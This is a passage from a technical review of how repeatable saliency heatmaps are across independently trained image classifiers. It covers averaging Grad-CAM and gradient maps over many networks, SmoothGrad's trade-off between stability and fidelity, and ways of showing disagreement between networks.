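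In *Explain To Me*, Crum, Tinsley and colleagues (2023) propose a measure of agreement between maps from networks trained independently to detect synthetic faces, using the same architecture, training method and data. They illustrate it with ten ResNets, and they expect well-trained networks to converge on the same regions. They applied the measure to ordinary networks and to networks penalised during training for ignoring areas that people had marked. This penalty might well make maps more repeatable, because every run has the same human annotations to match, but the maps would then partly reflect those annotations.

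Saving copies from several runs would combine this approach with that of Daroya and colleagues. If all the runs started from the same pretrained weights, comparing their maps after each epoch would show when the maps began to diverge and whether they kept diverging after accuracy levelled off.

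## Averaging heatmaps over many trained networks

If random choices during training change the heatmap, one remedy is to train many networks and average their maps. Woerl and colleagues propose this and call it marginalization. Averaging reduces training noise at a predictable rate. Judging by their signal-to-noise ratio, averaging intermediate-layer Grad-CAM maps from a handful of ResNets would produce a map as repeatable as a single network's top-layer map, but with 16 times as many cells. However, the average shows what the networks tend to highlight as a group, which may not match what any one of them highlights.

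### Why the error falls with the square root

Write $S(\theta_0, T)$ for the heatmap of a photograph, where $\theta_0$ stands for the network's starting weights and $T$ for the random choices during training, such as the order of the batches. The mean map is the average over everything that could have happened:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,T}\big[S(\theta_0, T)\big].$$

Nobody can train every possible network, so Woerl and colleagues estimate $\mu$ by training $n$ networks independently and averaging their maps.

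At any one pixel, network $i$'s value is the true mean plus an error $e_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of $n$ errors has a variance of $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{e_1 + \dots + e_n}{n}\Big) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The standard deviation is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The signal stays the same, so the SNR rises by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Averaging over four networks doubles the SNR, and averaging over 16 quadruples it.

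Woerl and colleagues calculate that averaging 30 networks raises the SNR about 5.5-fold and 50 networks about 7-fold, which they say lifts every method well above 1. That claim is too optimistic for the noisiest maps. Pure noise centred on zero has an SNR of 0.18 when measured with 30 networks. Multiplying that by 5.5 gives 1, even though the average contains no signal. After correcting for this effect, averaging 30 networks would leave the SNR of the SHAP maps on CIFAR10, which was the lowest in the study, slightly below 1.

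They also plotted the size of the estimated mean and standard deviation as they added networks, and both levelled off quickly. The plots cover input gradients for four photographs, not Grad-CAM.

The square-root rule assumes that the networks' errors are independent. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of $\rho$, the earlier formula for averaging gradients over a grid applies, with networks in place of cells, and the variance of the average never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. Networks that share starting weights could also share errors, which averaging would not remove. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares networks of similar accuracy and finds that their heatmaps tend to agree more when only the batch order or the dropout varies. The comparison uses four heatmap methods other than Grad-CAM, but it suggests giving each network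 its own starting weights. Otherwise the average may look stable but still depend on the shared starting weights.

### Five ResNet18s for a finer grid

The SNRs that Woerl and colleagues measured on Imagenette are enough to estimate how many networks an intermediate-layer map needs. The calculation below is not in their paper. An average over $n$ networks matches a single top-layer map when $\sqrt{n}$ times the intermediate-layer SNR reaches the top-layer SNR, so

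$$n \ge \Big(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{top}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{intermediate}}}\Big)^2 .$$

For ResNet18, this is $(2.363/1.171)^2 \approx 4.07$, which rounds up to five networks.

| Network | Intermediate layer, one network | Top layer, one network | Networks needed | Intermediate layer, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.171 | 2.363 | 5 | 2.62 |
| ResNet101 | 1.253 | 3.171 | 7 | 3.32 |
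| VGG19 | 0.748 | 1.370 | 4 | 1.50 |

Averaging the intermediate-layer maps of five ResNet18s therefore gives a map with 256 cells and about the same SNR as a single network's 16-cell top-layer map. Two such averages, each from a separate set of five networks, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.87, compared with 0.58 for two single intermediate-layer maps and 0.85 for two single top-layer maps.

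Averaging over the same five networks would also raise the top-layer map's SNR to about 5.3. The ratio between the two layers' SNRs stays the same, so the top layer is still the better choice for someone who only wants repeatability. Training more networks to gain resolution makes sense only if the repeatability of a single top-layer map is enough.

### What the calculation assumes

The main assumption is that the SNR measures the same thing at both layers. Chance scores may differ between the two layers' grids, which would change the number of networks in the table. Averaging also raises chance scores. The average of five maps of uniform noise has an SNR of about 3.9, higher than a single top-layer map from ResNet18 or ResNet101, but it is an almost even grey with no information about the photograph.

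The SNRs are also averages over many photographs. For a photograph with an SNR of 0.8 at the intermediate layer and 2.4 at the top, matching the top layer's SNR would require averaging heatmaps from nine networks rather than five.

If one network's maps are ten times as bright as the others', the average will mostly reflect that network's maps. Dividing each map by its norm before averaging prevents this, but it also gives a network with very little evidence for the class as much influence as one with a lot.

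A direct test would need only ten ResNet18s, which can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. For each split, one could average the intermediate-layer maps within each group, measure how well the two averages agree, and compare this with the agreement between single top-layer maps. Both layers would need a baseline agreement, measured between maps of different photographs.

### Noisy copies of one photograph

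SmoothGrad, by contrast, averages maps from a single network. For $m$ noisy copies of a photograph, as in *SmoothGrad* (2017), the average is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S(x + z_j), \qquad z_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

The standard deviation $s$ is usually 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021).

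A simple model shows why this removes speckle more easily than training noise. Suppose that a network's map differs from the population's mean map in two ways. One part of the difference has variance $\tau^2$ and is the same for every noisy copy, perhaps because this network always relies on the dog's ears. The other part has variance $\omega^2$ and changes from copy to copy. Averaging $m$ copies in each of $n$ networks leaves a variance of

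$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\tau^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{m}\Big).$$

If both variances are 1, averaging 100 copies in one network leaves a variance of 1.01, while averaging one copy from each of 100 networks leaves 0.02. More copies cannot remove the network's emphasis on ears. This would explain why SmoothGrad did not raise the SNR on Imagenette in the experiments by Woerl and colleagues.

### Smoother maps that agree more and explain less

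Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, are more positive about SmoothGrad. They studied how much a heatmap depends on the training data and proved an upper limit on its stability error. This error is based on the distance between a network's map and the average map over all possible training sets. It is the most this distance could change if one training image were different.

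For SmoothGrad, the limit is the one for plain input gradients multiplied by

$$\Big(\frac{K}{s}\Big)^{1/(\beta c + 1)},$$

where $K$ depends on the number of layers and the size of the weights, $c$ on the size of the training steps, and $\beta$ on how abruptly the gradient of the training loss can change. If $\beta c = 1$, doubling the noise $s$ multiplies the limit by about 0.71. With enough noise, the limit approaches zero. A lower limit does not prove a smaller error, however, because the true error could be far below the limit in both cases.

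Smoothing reduces fidelity, which Ye and Farnia define as closeness to the unsmoothed map of the same network. Their upper limit on the fidelity error grows in proportion to $s$. In experiments on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, adding more noise made maps from different networks more alike but moved them further from the original gradients, as the theory suggests. Some of that movement could be an improvement, since input gradients contain speckle that may have little to do with the prediction. This kind of fidelity doesn't measure whether hiding the highlighted pixels lowers the score.

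They also compared two ResNet50s they had trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows how closely the two networks' maps agreed before and after smoothing. Smoothing used 100 noisy copies of each photograph, with noise at 15% of the pixel range. Overlap is defined as in the study of image authenticity, but for the brightest 500 pixels.

| Method | SSIM before | SSIM after | Overlap before | Overlap after |
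|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.127 | 0.221 |

The theorems cover input gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, so Grad-CAM appears only in the experiments. Smoothing slightly lowered the SSIM between two networks' Grad-CAM maps and raised their overlap. Ye and Farnia found that smoothing sometimes changed one network's map a lot but not the other's, which would lower the SSIM.

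The unsmoothed Grad-CAM maps show how misleading SSIM can be. Their SSIM was 0.872, but an overlap of 0.110 means that they shared only about 20% of their brightest pixels. If the photographs were 224 pixels wide, 500 pixels would cover about half of one top-layer cell, so the overlap would depend mostly on whether both maps peaked in the same place, and evidently they often did not. Smoothing raised the shared portion to about 27%.

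These two networks were trained on different photographs, so the results combine training noise with the effect of new data and are hard to compare with the SNRs of Woerl and colleagues. Smoothing alone also tends to raise SSIM. The overlap for integrated gradients doubled, which suggests a real gain, although the heatmaps may only have matched better on where the object was.

Ye and Farnia recommend choosing the amount of noise to suit the purpose. Someone who wants to know why a network made a mistake needs fidelity, while someone looking for patterns in the data needs stability.

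### Averaging within regions and across methods

In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a method that takes less computation than training many networks. They divide the photograph into super-pixels, which are small regions of similar colour and texture, and average one network's input gradient within each region. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, this made the maps of separately trained networks considerably more similar, as measured by SSIM.

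Part of that increase is automatic because both networks' maps share the same region borders, as with XRAI on the chest X-rays. The method also loses all detail inside a region, whereas averaging intermediate-layer Grad-CAM maps keeps the fine grid but requires more training.

*Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) combines explanations by averaging and by several voting rules. One experiment compared combining explanations from networks trained on separate parts of the data with combining those from networks that shared all their training data, and found no meaningful difference. This is mildly reassuring for averaging over networks trained on the same photographs, but the paper gives no figures for this experiment, and Grad-CAM was not among its ten explanation methods.

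Their other experiment combined the ten methods' explanations of a single network. Simple averaging often did worse than the best individual method. On ImageNet with a ResNet18, for example, the average scored 0.37 on a test that masks the highlighted patches, while the best method scored 0.34 (lower is better). Filtering out explanations that did not fit the voting rule's assumptions lowered the score to between 0.30 and 0.32.

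This result does not count against averaging over training runs. Each method has its own systematic errors, so the maps from ten methods may not vary around the correct map. Heatmaps from separately trained networks of one architecture vary around a common mean by definition, though that mean may not be useful.

### A map that no network follows

Suppose that half the networks recognise a dog by its ears and half by its coat. If we write each heatmap as two numbers, one for the ears and one for the coat, the maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their mean is (0.5, 0.5). Averaging 50 networks would estimate this mean precisely, but none of the networks uses both features equally, as the mean map suggests.

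*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) provides some evidence of such blurring in practice. It compares smoothed input gradients from five networks with those from all five combined. The combined map seemed to contain information from every network, but some areas that were central to individual networks stood out less. The comparison was visual and did not include Grad-CAM.

Networks with different maps may also behave differently. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that, in ensembles trained on four image collections, networks with more similar Grad-CAM maps usually agreed more in their predictions. Even identical predictions would not guarantee similar maps. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two classifiers can give every input the same label yet have unrelated gradients almost everywhere.

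Blurring matters most when the aim is to check one particular network. A hospital might use a melanoma classifier that relies on the dark corners of the photograph, while 29 other networks trained in the same way do not. If the corners have a value of 1 in the first network's map and 0 in the others, their value in the mean of all 30 maps is about 0.03, which would hide the fault that the hospital needs to find.

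The mean heatmap is a better choice than a single map for learning about the data, because the random effects of one training run are irrelevant to that purpose. As an informal illustration, Woerl and colleagues generated images that strongly activated a class, using either a single ResNet18 or the averaged gradients of 20. The images from the 20 networks often looked cleaner and showed more complete features of the class.

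But averaging removes only what varies between runs. If all the networks learn to rely on dark corners, the mean map will show those corners clearly. It will also keep any bias from the architecture or training settings, as Woerl and colleagues acknowledge. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), the study of image authenticity, even averages over ten runs differed widely between architectures.

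### Using all the networks to make the prediction

One answer to the objection is to use the whole group of networks for the prediction too. The mean map then explains the system in use. For Grad-CAM, this holds exactly under one condition. Suppose that the group's logit is the average of its $n$ networks' logits, and treat all their feature maps as the channels of one very wide layer. The weight of channel $k$ in network $i$ is now $\alpha_{i,k}/n$, so the Grad-CAM map before the final ReLU is

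$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k} \frac{\alpha_{i,k}}{n}\,A^k_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_i ,$$

where $L_i$ is the map of network $i$, also before its ReLU. The condition is that the ReLU comes after the averaging. If two networks have values of 3 and −3 in a cell, the average is 0, but applying the ReLU first would give 1.5. Rescaling each map before averaging would also break the equality.

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for input gradients and integrated gradients, but does not cover Grad-CAM.

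Black and colleagues tested groups of networks that vote on the class and give no answer if the vote is too close. With ten networks per group, the groups never contradicted one another on the test images, and they gave no answer for 5.9% of clothing images and 3.2% of images of colorectal tissue. The input gradients of different groups also agreed more as the groups grew. The map matches the prediction less closely than with averaged logits, because a vote counts only each network's top class. Every prediction also requires running all ten networks.

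### Showing the spread beside the mean

The mean alone does not show whether the networks produce similar heatmaps. Showing the standard deviation at each pixel helps, but it can fail to reveal separate strategies. In the dog example, the standard deviation is 0.5 for both the ears and the coat. It would also be 0.5 if the networks' use of the ears were independent of their use of the coat, with a quarter of the networks using both and a quarter using neither. Individual maps would distinguish the two cases.

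Percentiles can also show disagreement. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes maps of a chosen percentile of the values at each pixel instead of their mean, with low percentiles giving a more cautious map. Bykov and colleagues tested this with relevance propagation on 100 separately trained networks that recognised handwritten digits on busy backgrounds. In the 5th-percentile map, over 99.9% of the positive values fell on the digit, compared with 94% in the mean map and 77% in the 95th-percentile map. But the 5th-percentile map missed most of the digit, while the 95th-percentile map covered much more of it. For the dog, the 5th-percentile map would be blank and the 95th-percentile map would highlight both the ears and the coat.

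Bykov and colleagues also sorted individual maps into groups and averaged each group separately. For one picture of trousers, they found seven groups, each highlighting a different pattern. Those maps came from random dropout in a single trained network, so the result does not show how many strategies would appear across separate training runs.

The most useful display for the hospital would show its own network's map beside the mean and standard deviation of the other networks' maps. If the corners have a value of 0.9 in its map but average 0.1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference of eight standard deviations would be a strong reason to investigate.

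Finding rare strategies takes more networks than reducing noise does. If one network in ten relies on a particular feature, there is a 59% chance that a sample of five will include no such network. With 30 networks, the chance is about 4%. Averaging five ResNet18s may therefore produce a steady intermediate-layer map but reveal little about how many different strategies networks use to recognise a dog.
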